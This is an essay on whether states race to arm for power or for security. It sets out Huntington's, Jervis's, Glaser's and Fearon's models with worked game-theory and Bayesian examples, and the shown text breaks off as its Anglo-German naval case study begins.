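# Power and security as motives for arms races, from battleships to military AI

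## Arming for power and arming for security

An arms race is a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, each responding to the other. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons after 1945. Many people now use the term for the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), both in weapons and in the more general systems that companies hope to build. People have long disagreed about why states race, and their explanations fall into two broad kinds. A state may arm to get something it does not have, such as territory, influence or a rival's submission, or because it fears losing what it has. Much of policy depends on which motive a rival has. In what political scientists call the spiral model, firmness may frighten an already fearful rival into arming further.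 In the deterrence model, a rival that seeks gains may see restraint as an opportunity.

In *Arms Races* (1958), the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington allowed for both motives. He defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, "resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Conflicting purposes, where each state wants an outcome that would harm the other, suggest the power motive, which is arming to gain. Mutual fears, where each expects to be the victim, suggest the security motive, which is arming to protect what the state has against a threat it perceives. Huntington did not build a typology on the phrase, and it does not rule out a race in which one state arms for gain and its rival arms only out of fear. That is probably the case most people have in mind when they blame one side for a race.

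His definition leaves out a lot of military spending. A government may buy weapons to prop up an industry or reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain force whatever other states do. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without reference to any particular rival. An arms race requires two states that disagree about the proper balance of power between them, and each must base its forces on the other's. Each can easily come to fear the other, because it relies on estimates of the other's strength and armed services tend to estimate high. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than the German army, while the French believed the German army was larger by 134,000. Each could therefore sincerely believe that it was catching up, although the two agreed about the armies of third countries.

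The power motive can be called positive, because it aims at gaining, and the security motive negative, because it aims at not losing. "Positive" doesn't imply approval, since a conqueror's motive is positive in this sense. Other writers use these words differently. In *Quiet Cataclysm*, the political scientist John Mueller (1995) calls it a "negative arms race" when two rivals cut their forces as tension falls. His early example is the border between the United States and British Canada, where both sides had built forts and kept warships in reserve for decades. They had settled most of their quarrels by the early 1870s, and the forts became museums without any formal agreement. A post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts a negative race in this sense with "a positive one", meaning the ordinary build-up. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) comes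 closer to the distinction between motives when he separates weapons for the "positive accomplishment" of a state's own military missions from weapons that offset or negate an opponent's. But he is describing what the forces are for, not what the state wants. Mueller describes both motives more plainly in his chapter on negative arms races, where he writes that leaders arm because they see a "threat or opportunity".

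### Who starts and who answers

Huntington calls the state that starts a race by increasing its arms the challenger, and the state that has to respond the challenged state. Initiator and joiner are neutral terms for the same pair. Before the race, both sides accept a balance, which may be unequal. For example, the French navy stayed at roughly two-thirds of British strength from the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s. The challenger wants to change the balance, and in nine races out of ten, by Huntington's count, it demands parity or superiority. He insisted that he was not judging a state's decision by calling it the challenger, only identifying the point at which action and reaction began.

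His list of reasons for a challenger's discontent supports this. Some challengers thought that their growing economy, trade and population entitled them to a larger share of military power, and he cites Germany in 1898, the United States in 1916 and the Soviet Union in 1946. In Germany and Japan in 1934, nationalist or militarist groups had come to power and refused to accept an inferiority that other groups in their societies had tolerated. These look like power motives. But France in 1841 and 1875 and England in 1884 started races because relations with another power had soured and they had decided that their security required more arms, so a state that starts a race may be acting simply out of fear.

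A joiner may be greedy, since a rival's programme gives a government an excuse to build forces it wanted anyway. In 1887 Bismarck, the German chancellor, used French agitation for a larger army to win approval for expanding his own. Combining role and motive gives four positions, and each has a possible historical example.

| | For power | For security |
|---|---|---|
| Initiates the race | Germany from 1934, throwing off the limits of the Treaty of Versailles | France in the 1870s, rebuilding its army after its defeat by Germany |
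| Joins the race | Japan after 1916, answering the American naval programme while pressing for a dominant position in China | England in the 1840s, enlarging its navy to hold its lead over France |

The rows follow Huntington's account of who moved first, but the columns are a matter of interpretation, and two of the entries are uncertain. Japan had reason to fear the American fleet but also wanted freedom to act in China. France in the 1870s feared another German invasion but also wanted back Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871. The rows are somewhat uncertain too, because Huntington names England among the challengers of 1884 but, in discussing how challenged states respond, describes it as facing a Russian and French challenge at the end of the century.

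For Huntington, the roles of challenger and challenged help explain when war is likely. He thought a race was most dangerous near its beginning, at two moments. The first comes when the challenged state reacts to the challenger's initial increases. It can look for allies or build up its own forces at once, and in either case peace remains possible. It can also attack while it is still stronger, as German leaders considered doing in 1875 when French rearmament was beginning to succeed, and as Israel did in 1956, at least in part because Egypt had begun to rearm from Soviet sources. If it does nothing for the time being, the second dangerous moment comes when the challenger reaches its goal and the challenged state realizes the danger and tries frantically to recover its position. The challenger sees these efforts as preparation for war. It is unwilling to give back what it has won, and it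 may decide to fight while its advantage lasts. Huntington saw this pattern in the late French and British response to German rearmament in the 1930s.

At that point, a state hurrying to recover lost ground acts from fear, but looks ambitious to the other side. Huntington thought that if the two states get through the early years, each comes to expect the other's regular increases, and a long race is much more likely to end peacefully than in war. The evidence for this is thin. He listed thirteen races since 1840, one of them still running, and the result depends on how he dated them. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, reports Mueller's complaint that Huntington ended the Anglo-German naval race in 1912 and so counted it as peaceful, when there is a good case for dating its end to 1914.

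### Mixed and changing motives

Discussions of why states arm tend to conflate the political question of whether a state wants to preserve or change the existing order with the military question of whether it is building forces to deter an attack or to fight a war. The answer to one does not settle the other. A state that is content with its borders may still want forces that can win a war because it doubts that deterrence will last, while a state that wants to redraw the map may be satisfied with a deterrent that keeps outsiders from interfering as it does so. In a 1982 essay on Soviet nuclear policy, for example, Gray thought that Soviet planners aimed to survive and fight a nuclear war whatever the Americans built, but he also warned against concluding too quickly that Moscow was deliberately heading for clear superiority.

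States are hard to sort by motive because their motives are mixed and change with capability. A state that could only hope to survive may become ambitious once it has the means. Huntington's account of Germany before 1914 shows how quickly motives can change. After the Army Law of 1893, German leaders believed that no power on the continent could surpass their army, so they stopped expanding it and turned to building a navy. In 1911 they suddenly noticed that France and Russia together outmatched them on land and, alarmed, made strenuous last-minute efforts to enlarge the army again. Any description of Germany's motive therefore has to specify the period, and probably the branch of the armed forces as well.

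In 1974, Gray asked what reasons a state might have for entering an arms race. He warned against relying on any single explanation, because different parties on both sides wage a race for different reasons. Some of the rationales he discusses are defensive. States that seem to want regional or global hegemony do sometimes emerge, and a vigorous arms race is one way to discourage them. Other rationales concern gain, such as using armaments for diplomatic leverage. Still others, such as prestige, rivalry between armed services and the vested interests of arms producers, do not fit easily into either category.

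Gray's explanation of the German naval programme includes several motives. Germany wanted "a place in the sun", greater value as an ally, and a means of pressing Britain to stay neutral in a continental war. For a later stage, he adds a fleet that would constrain British imperial policy and protect the German coast. Protecting the coast is clearly a security motive. The other motives are mostly about gaining something, though a Germany that feared a war on two fronts also had defensive reasons to want British neutrality. Gray did not claim to have settled the matter, and noted that historians had not settled it either. He added that a race may continue after the quarrel behind it has faded, because military bureaucracies lag behind political leaders. By 1982 he was willing to consider whether "arms race" was mainly a metaphor that tempted people to study weapons apart from the political antagonism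 that produced them.

If a state can arm for both power and security, it makes sense to assess each motive separately. Charles Glaser, an American theorist of international relations, does this in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), where he separates what a state wants from how safe it is. A security seeker would leave others alone if it felt safe, while what he calls a greedy state wants to change the status quo even when it is safe. A greedy state can also be insecure, wanting gains for their own sake and fearing attack as well. Either motive alone would give it a reason to arm.

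Mueller's account of how governments decide on war helps to make these types exact. A would-be attacker, he suggests, compares the world it has at peace with the world that war would probably bring. Call the value of the present peace S, the net value of fighting and winning W, the net value of fighting and losing L, and the chance of winning p. Put into symbols, war is the better choice when

p × W + (1 − p) × L > S

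For a security seeker that feels safe, S is greater than W, so it would not want a war even if it were certain to win. Mueller's example is the United States, which could easily overrun Canada but prefers Canada as it is. For a greedy state, W is greater than S even though nobody threatens it, and only a poor chance of winning or severe consequences for losing would deter it.

Fear lowers S, the value a state puts on today's peace. S includes what the state expects of the future, so it falls when a government foresees an attack on itself. If it falls far enough, a security seeker may strike first. An insecure greedy state has a high W to begin with, and its S is falling too.

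Weapons act mainly on p, and this is where the trouble starts. New divisions raise the owner's chance of winning and lower the rival's. A greedy state buys them for the first effect and a security seeker for the second, but each gets both, and the rival's position worsens by the same amount either way. (A greedy state may not even have to fight. Huntington thought that superiority in armaments might bring a state the fruits of war without the risks.)

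The insecure greedy state is the hardest to deal with. A credible promise to leave it alone raises S but leaves W unchanged, so some of the temptation to attack remains. Arming against it lowers its chance of winning, but may also convince it that an attack is coming, which lowers S too. Policymakers have to combine reassurance and arming in the right proportions, usually without knowing how much of the state's behaviour comes from greed and how much from fear.

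### Safety through dominance

Offensive realists think the distinction drawn so far, between wanting to gain and wanting to be safe, hardly shows in how great powers behave. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, starts in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) from a few assumptions. No authority above states protects them. Every great power has some ability to hurt the others. No government can be certain what another intends, and even a peaceable one cannot bind its successors. All great powers want to survive, and they think about how to do it. Mearsheimer argues that under these conditions no amount of power lets a prudent state relax. The best guarantee of survival is to be far stronger than every neighbour and, if possible, to dominate the whole region, so a state should take power from others whenever it can do so with acceptable losses, even if it has no desire for conquest.

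States have often sought superior power as a means to security. As wars became more total in the nineteenth century, and their outcome came to depend more on what states had prepared in peacetime, professional officers began to press for what Huntington calls a "safe superiority". Britain's two-power standard, which it wrote into the Naval Defence Act of 1889, required a fleet equal to the next two combined, to keep an empire that Britain already had. Even conquest can have this motive. Japan drove into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly to control supplies that an enemy could cut off in wartime. Attacking is also not always as reckless as it looks in hindsight. Mueller cites an estimate by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that the attacker quickly and decisively lost only 10 per cent of the wars since Napoleon's defeat, although avoiding a quick defeat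 does not mean that the attacker ended up safer.

Defensive realists, among them Kenneth Waltz and Glaser, accept most of the starting conditions but reject the conclusion that states should seek dominance. They argue that a bid for dominance frightens other states, which then arm and form alliances, leaving the state that made the bid in more danger than before. This argument rests on the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. A state that understands the dilemma will often do better to stop once it has enough power to be secure.

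The German navy is their best example, and Huntington had already drawn the lesson from it. The fleet was supposed to make Britain wary of fighting Germany, because a damaged British navy would be vulnerable to France and Russia. Instead it drove Britain towards France and Russia, and the plan lost the hostile third powers it relied on. Huntington also observed that a state that is already ahead seldom tries to widen its lead, since going from two-to-one to three-to-one rarely adds enough security to justify the expense and the political tension. If states never felt safe enough, one would expect those in the lead to try it more often.

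Mearsheimer answers that a state that passes up an expensive bid for more power has weighed the expense and will try again when it is lower. That may be so, but it makes his theory harder to test, because a state waiting for a better moment looks the same as a state that is satisfied with the power it has.

Mueller disputes an earlier step in the theory. Waltz and Mearsheimer expect mistrust and conflict wherever no government stands above states, but Mueller thinks this happens only where governments regard violence as a suitable way of doing business. Americans and Canadians stopped arming against each other even though no authority stood above them and there was a large military imbalance between them. An offensive realist could reply that the United States already dominated its continent by then and had nothing left to fear there. Because the case fits both explanations, it doesn't favor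 either.

Offensive realism does show that seeking superiority is poor evidence of greed, but that does not mean greed makes no difference. A greedy state would keep arming even if it were made safe, whereas a security seeker would stop. Nobody can test this, and a rival planning its own forces may care more about the weapons it faces than about the reasons for them. The reasons still matter to anyone choosing between reassurance and firmness, so the aim of a build-up has to be judged separately from the means. Around 1900 Britain wanted overwhelming superiority at sea, chiefly to keep what it had. Germany, early in its programme, planned a fleet well short of parity, and if Gray's list of motives is right, it did so mainly to make gains. Someone who judged the two countries' aims by the size of their fleets would have taken Britain for the aggressive power. Through the decade after 1898,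 Germans repeatedly feared that the British were about to attack.

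## What a build-up reveals about a rival's motives

A government usually cannot tell why a rival is arming. It has a rough count of the new ships or missiles and the public statements of the rival's leaders, and from these it must choose between arming in reply, making threats and offering to stop. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described the spiral and deterrence models as two ways that choice goes wrong. Both models trace wars to a government's mistaken belief about how the other side will react.

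### Firmness or concessions

In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, expecting it to behave better. The other state is frightened or offended instead, and either widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for those it already had. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, which makes the second more hostile still. Two states with only a small quarrel can end up at war this way. If the model is right, conciliation is the safer policy.

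In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession to satisfy its rival, but the rival believes that its own threats produced the concession, so it makes more threats and demands. When the conceding state eventually warns that it will fight, the rival no longer believes such warnings, so it goes too far and war follows. On this account, a state should stand firm from the beginning. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's book, the deterrence model needs two misperceptions where the spiral model needs one. The conceding state misjudges the effect of its concession, and the rival then misjudges how serious the later threats are.

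Either policy does harm when a government applies it to the wrong rival. British policy towards Hitler is the standard example of misplaced concessions. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces it partly to the British belief that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, which inclined them to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with the existing order. France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it kept a larger army than Britain did and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Jervis thinks a state with such high security requirements risks setting off a spiral.

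The effect of a concession depends on whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is one. According to the MIT notes, an aggressor that knows this assumes that everyone else does too, so it takes a concession as a sign of weakness. Other aggressors forget each aggressive act as soon as they have committed it. The notes cite Germany under Wilhelm II as an example and suggest that concessions to such a state may be safer. Concessions are more dangerous with a strong rival, which is more likely to attribute them to its threats than to the justice of its claims. They are also dangerous if they would help the rival take more.

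Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, faults both models for leaving out some kinds of adversary, above all the state that is both insecure and greedy. He also warns against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general. The model assumes that the adversary is very greedy, that the two sides share few interests, and that the adversary knows the state facing it wants no gains. It also assumes that concessions look weak and that weakness on one issue damages a state's credibility on others. Deterrence theory in general leaves these questions largely open, so a government can believe in deterrence and still think that a particular rival is frightened.

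### A game of arming and restraint

A small game shows why two peaceful states might arm anyway. Each state chooses to arm or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative values that a state puts on each result, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Security seeker arms | 3 | 2 |
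| Greedy state holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Greedy state arms | 4 | 2 |

A security seeker likes joint restraint best. Let q be the chance, in its judgement, that the rival will hold back. The two choices are then worth

holding back: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

arming: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

A state that wants nothing from its neighbour does at least as well by holding back as by arming when q, the chance that the neighbour holds back, is 1/2 or more. So it will arm if it thinks the neighbour will probably arm. A greedy state would rather be the only one with new weapons, so it values that outcome at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, the reverse of the first state's values. Arming is then worth 1 more than holding back whatever the rival does, so a greedy state always arms.

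The security seeker has the preferences of a player in the Stag Hunt, a story Jervis takes from Rousseau. The hunters would all rather share a stag than eat rabbit, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves his post. Each man will therefore chase a passing rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. The greedy state has the preferences of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where trust doesn't help in a single round because each player does better by defecting even if the other cooperates.

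British officials once reasoned in nearly this way. In a 1903 army memorandum, they considered the possible results of building railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. The officials favoured building. Jervis points out that they never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, the outcome a security seeker should like best.

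The threshold of 1/2 depends on the values in the table, especially how bad it is to be the only one unarmed. Jervis thinks fear of that outcome is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state resilient enough to value it at 1.5 instead of 1 can hold back when there is only a 1/3 chance that its rival will too. A state that values it at 0 needs a chance of 2/3, and one that expected to be destroyed would need near certainty. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which British leaders rejected. The two states acted differently because of their geography, so their conduct is little evidence of which was greedier.

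Even a modest chance that a rival is greedy makes restraint harder. With these values, a security seeker holds back only if it sees at least a 1/2 chance that its rival will too. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the rival is greedy and so will not hold back. It must then be at least 71 per cent sure that a peaceful rival would hold back (0.5 divided by 0.7), and a peaceful rival makes the same calculation about it. Once the chance of greed passes 1/2, no security seeker with these values holds back.

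### How far to revise an estimate

Now suppose that the rival arms. How much more likely is it to be greedy? That depends on how often each type of state arms. Keep the starting estimate of 0.3, and let greedy states arm 90 per cent of the time, since a few will be short of money or waiting for a better moment. If security seekers are frightened enough to arm 60 per cent of the time, Bayes's rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

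(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

If security seekers feel safe and arm only 10 per cent of the time, the same build-up gives

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody knows the true frequencies. In general, arming reveals least about a state's motives where fear is greatest, because frightened states then behave much like greedy ones. But the estimated chance that the rival is greedy rises in both calculations, so a government can worry more when its rival arms without being biased, even though the rival may have armed out of fear.

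The revised estimate also affects what the observer does next, so one round of arming from fear has made another more likely. At 0.79, the chance that the rival will hold back is at most 0.21, so an observer that seeks security will arm. At 0.39, it might hold back, but only if it is about 82 per cent sure that a peaceful rival would do the same.

An observer who underestimates how frightened a rival is will read too much aggression into its build-up. If security seekers arm 60 per cent of the time but the observer thinks they arm 10 per cent of the time, it will put the probability that the rival is aggressive at 0.79 instead of 0.39. Jervis finds this mistake in the American debate over the NATO treaty in 1949. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember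 the biblical saying that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was itself evidence of Soviet aggression. American opinion later shifted, and by the mid-1970s 36 per cent of military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

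The MIT notes give several reasons for this sort of blindness. Leaders think well of themselves, believe circumstances forced their own harsh acts on them, and assume the other side knows this. Schoolbooks leave out the injuries a country has done to others, so its citizens mistake foreign grievances for malice. Governments may also expect threatened states to give in, when they actually resist. Spirals can also occur without this blindness. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and "tragic spirals" for those that come from real competition for security.

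Restraint is also evidence of a rival's motives. If a rival holds back, the estimated probability that it is greedy falls from 0.3 to about 0.10 in the first calculation, where security seekers are frightened, and to about 0.05 in the second. A promise to hold back leaves the estimate at 0.3 if both types would make it equally readily. Restraint is more informative than such a promise because greedy states and security seekers have different payoffs from holding back. An act is a costly signal if it reveals a state's aims because a state with other aims would lose too much by doing it. In the game, holding back lowers a greedy state's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does. It lowers a security seeker's payoff by 1 if the rival arms, but raises it by 1 if the rival also holds back.

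### Weapons for attack and weapons for defence

The weapons of the day partly determine how often security seekers need to arm. Jervis considers the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. He also considers whether an observer can tell forces for attack from forces for defence.

The balance between attack and defence affects both the cost of a race and the danger of a crisis. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, it can restore its safety with a smaller addition than its rival's. The rival's next addition can be smaller again, and the race dies down. The danger of a crisis depends on whether striking first brings an advantage. In 1914 both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Nobody believed this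 about the war at sea, since submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

When offence has a large enough advantage over defence, even a state that seeks only security may attack. In 1799 the Directory, which then governed France, wanted to keep what the Revolution had won and sought no new conquests. But it thought only quick victories could break up the coalition against it, so neighbouring states faced attack even though France's motive was security.

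Combining the two features gives what Jervis calls four worlds, and a build-up means something different in each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Forces for attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous world. Security seekers arm and act like aggressors, so arming reveals very little | Security seekers frighten each other somewhat but can all be fairly safe. The amount a state spends gives some evidence of its aims |
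| Forces for attack and defence look different | Aggression is possible, but a state can defend itself without threatening others. Its choice of weapons gives warning | The safest world. Security seekers have no reason to buy weapons for attack, so buying them is strong evidence of greed |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world of strong defences and ambiguous weapons. In that world, a state seeking security can often be safe with fewer arms than its likely opponent. By settling for fewer, it shows that it can't or doesn't want to change the status quo, at least for now. A larger force than defence seems to require is harder to interpret, because an insecure state might want it as much as an aggressive one.

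Leaders may misjudge what weapons can do. European governments before 1914 thought that attack had a large advantage, and they behaved much as states would in the most dangerous world. But once war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had foreseen this, they would have been in the safest world, and Germany and France could have fortified their frontiers and waited. So judging how much fear lay behind a build-up requires knowing what kind of war the government expected.

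Offensive weapons are often difficult to tell from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Forts can protect one frontier while an army attacks across another. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered this kind of objection by saying that people could recognize clear cases on either side without a fine line between them. Fixed guns and fortifications cannot occupy another country's territory, and delegates at the talks mostly agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery were especially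 useful to an attacker.

Scholars still disagree about how much a build-up reveals. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study armament in Greece and Turkey, think the debate has lost its appeal because nobody has solved the problem of definition. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) reports that offensive realists see no hope of inferring intent from a state's forces, because an aggressor has an incentive to conceal what it wants. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) disputes the idea that offensive advantage always makes matters worse, using a formal model to argue that more of it can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. The clear cases, such as forts, survive these objections better than the rest, because even a greedy state that hides its plans will find it hard to conquer anyone with forts.

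### When arming makes sense

Sometimes a security seeker is right to arm. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether any given build-up is the best way for the state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require more arms, arming is its best policy, even if the build-up provokes a war. Otherwise, the build-up and any race that follows leave the state less secure. Glaser regards these ill-judged races as the dangerous ones because they make war unnecessarily likely.

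Applying the test requires looking at the world from the arming state's position. A powerful state has more to spend and is more likely to win a race. But Glaser (2012) argues that it is a grave mistake to consider only power, because distance, water and nuclear weapons can make a state hard to attack even when its adversary is much richer. A state with those advantages has less need for a large build-up than one with an open frontier. Two rivals can also pass the test at once. If attack is easy and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, each may be right to arm against the other.

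A build-up is evidence of a state's motives mainly when it does not suit the state's circumstances. In his 1992 article, Glaser separated offensive forces that a state needs from those it could do without, and he thought a rival was more likely to see bad intentions behind the unneeded ones. But he allowed that a government might also build such forces to trade away in arms talks, or because of domestic politics. An ill-suited build-up therefore doesn't by itself show whether a government is greedy or has judged badly.

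### Racing without any doubt

Two states can race to arm even when each knows everything about the other's aims. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, shows this with a model in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011). In each period, both states decide whether to build one unit of arms, see what the other built, and then decide whether to attack. Arms carry over from one period to the next. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, where m is more than 1. A higher m means a greater advantage for defence.

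Both states start with nothing. If one built a single unit while the other built none, it could conquer the other, so both build. They go on until each has a units, where a is the first whole number at which one extra unit would no longer be enough to win:

a + 1 < m × a

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, the race stops at one unit each. At two to one it stops at two units, at 1.5 to one it stops at three, and at 1.1 to one it stops at eleven. If the required ratio falls to one to one, the race never stops. Neither state attacks during the race, and neither has misunderstood anything. Each would take the other over if it could do so easily enough, and each arms to deny the other that opportunity.

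In a fuller version of the model, where the outcome of a war is uncertain, the stopping point is higher if the states are greedier, if war is cheaper or if offence has more of an advantage. It is also higher if they are worse at noticing when the other has begun to build, so a very large arsenal may reflect poor monitoring rather than great ambition. The states may even fight at the start because they would rather gamble on a war than pay for the race.

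When Fearon pairs a security seeker with a greedy state, the security seeker arms more on average, which makes it harder to infer greed from arms. The security seeker needs weapons to deter attack or blackmail, whereas the greedy state has no reason to pay for a large army if it cannot gain anything with it. The race ends peacefully if only the security seeker builds, but if only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions.

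The earlier inference assumed that greedy states arm more often than security seekers. If greedy states armed 50 per cent of the time and security seekers 70 per cent, a build-up would lower the estimated probability that a rival is greedy from 0.3 to about 0.23. Fearon's result can't replace the earlier figures, because in his model each side already knows which type the other is, and he calls his analysis of this pairing partial. But the result means that anyone who treats a build-up as a sign of greed has to explain why a greedy state in that position would expect to gain from the weapons.

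Power itself may also make states afraid. Caleb Pomeroy of the University of Toronto disputes the assumption behind most foreign-policy thinking that power brings security. Pomeroy (2025) made the case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In his research article *The Damocles Delusion*, he argues that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling, mental shortcuts and existing beliefs, and so tend to exaggerate threats. His evidence includes experiments with Americans and Chinese, as well as studies of American decision-makers during the Cold War and Russian ones before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

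If Pomeroy is right, a powerful state that claims to feel threatened may mean it, even when its rivals find the claim absurd. Its fear could also grow with its arsenal, whatever the rival does. Powerful states seeking security would then arm more often than outsiders expect, and their build-ups would reveal less about their motives. But answers in an experiment are very different from a cabinet's decision to build a fleet, and leaders who want gains have every reason to talk about threats. The finding is a reason not to dismiss such talk automatically, but it cannot show that a particular government was sincere.

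### What comes before a race

A single build-up may reveal little about motive, but a large number of them might show when races are likely to start. The political scientist Toby Rider ran one of the first systematic statistical tests in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013). He reasons that a perceived threat is not enough to explain a race, because races are costly and both sides would do better to settle their disagreement beforehand. He suggests that states race because they are uncertain about each other, and that racing reveals information. His tests support this. Conventional arms races were most likely where the stakes were high and uncertainty was great, as in rivalries over territory and early in a new leader's tenure.

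The result for new leaders fits the idea that states enter arms races to learn about each other, since outsiders know least about a leader who has just taken office. But a new leader may also have new aims, and those aims, rather than uncertainty about the leader, could cause the race. Territorial disputes are no easier to interpret, since a state may want a province for power or for security. Rider's finding also doesn't contradict Fearon's model, because uncertainty can make arms races more common without being necessary for them.

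Spending figures do not show motives, so many researchers study what they call mutual military build-ups, periods in which two states' forces grow at the same time. Nioutsikos and colleagues, like Huntington, count such a build-up as an arms race only if the states are arming against each other. Some scholars assume a competitive motive wherever two states are long-standing rivals. Nioutsikos and colleagues object that a rivalry can last for generations while build-ups start and stop, so rivalry alone cannot explain when they happen.

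Their own sample is a single rivalry over nearly two centuries, between Greece and the Ottoman Empire from 1828 and then between Greece and Turkey. They divide the rivalry into periods by its intensity, work out how fast each side's military spending normally grew in each period, and look for times when both sides exceeded their normal rates together. They find some mutual build-ups that earlier studies missed. One of those studies had found build-ups in 1934–1936 and 1975–1978 but classed only the later one as a possible arms race. Another had found none at all, even though the rivalry included four wars and a competition in dreadnought battleships.

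In other statistical work, Susan Sample found that build-ups among major powers were associated with the outbreak of war before 1945 but not afterwards. This doesn't establish whether the states involved were greedy or afraid. Nioutsikos and colleagues conclude that researchers can use statistics to decide where to look, but that only qualitative work can establish why the states armed.

### Four kinds of evidence

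Jervis advised people debating policy towards an adversary to ask what the adversary could do that would test their view of it. The most useful evidence is something a greedy state would do much more often than a security seeker, or the reverse. Four kinds of evidence are worth looking for in any race: a state's internal documents, the weapons it chose, its response to offers to limit arms, and its conduct after the threat had gone.

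Internal documents show what leaders said to each other when they were not trying to impress the rival. Before the First World War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts after losing to the Greek navy, and Greece ordered its own in reply. Spending figures could show these orders, but not that the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the officer Ioannis Metaxas were seriously exploring a preventive war because the Ottoman ships would arrive first. The outbreak of the World War prevented a Greek attack, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet. Private papers can also mislead because, as Glaser notes, a state may justify greedy acts as self-defence and come to believe its own justification.

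The choice of weapons is easier to observe while a race is going on. Purchases reveal most about a state's motives when it would not need them for its own protection, given its geography and what its leaders believed about war. Governments already reason this way, sometimes on slight evidence. In 1906 Britain told Russia that a district of Persia could matter strategically to Russia only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier or to put pressure on Britain by seeming to wish it. Jervis warns that such inferences are especially likely to be wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. A state may therefore judge a rival's forces excessive for defence when the rival considers them barely sufficient.

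A state that arms for security should be interested in an offer of arms limits if the terms leave it able to defend itself and it can check that the other side complies. A greedy state has less reason to accept, because the limits would take away the gains it was arming for. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left the Japanese fleet too small to win far from home and the American fleet without the protected bases that would have made an attack on Japan easier. A state's response is weaker evidence of its motives if it refuses a ratio that would leave it exposed, or accepts limits because it is short of money or wants time.

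The best evidence for telling the two motives apart is what a state does after a threat has gone. If its enemy collapses, makes peace or falls far behind, a state that armed only from fear should slow down, as Britain and the United States did along the Canadian border. A state that keeps building, or begins to use its forces to press new demands, probably wanted more than security. But it may be facing a new threat, its armed services may be defending their budgets, or its ambitions may have grown with its strength during the race. This evidence also arrives late, so it helps historians more than a government that has to respond during the race.

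## The Anglo-German naval race, 1898–1912

Between 1898 and 1912 Germany tried to build a navy that Britain would have to respect, and Britain responded by outbuilding it. Britain's motive is fairly clear. The country lived on imported food and governed an overseas empire, and it wanted to keep command of the sea because both depended on it. Historians still disagree about what Germany wanted, even though they can read much of what German naval leaders wrote to each other.

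### From the first navy law to the Haldane mission

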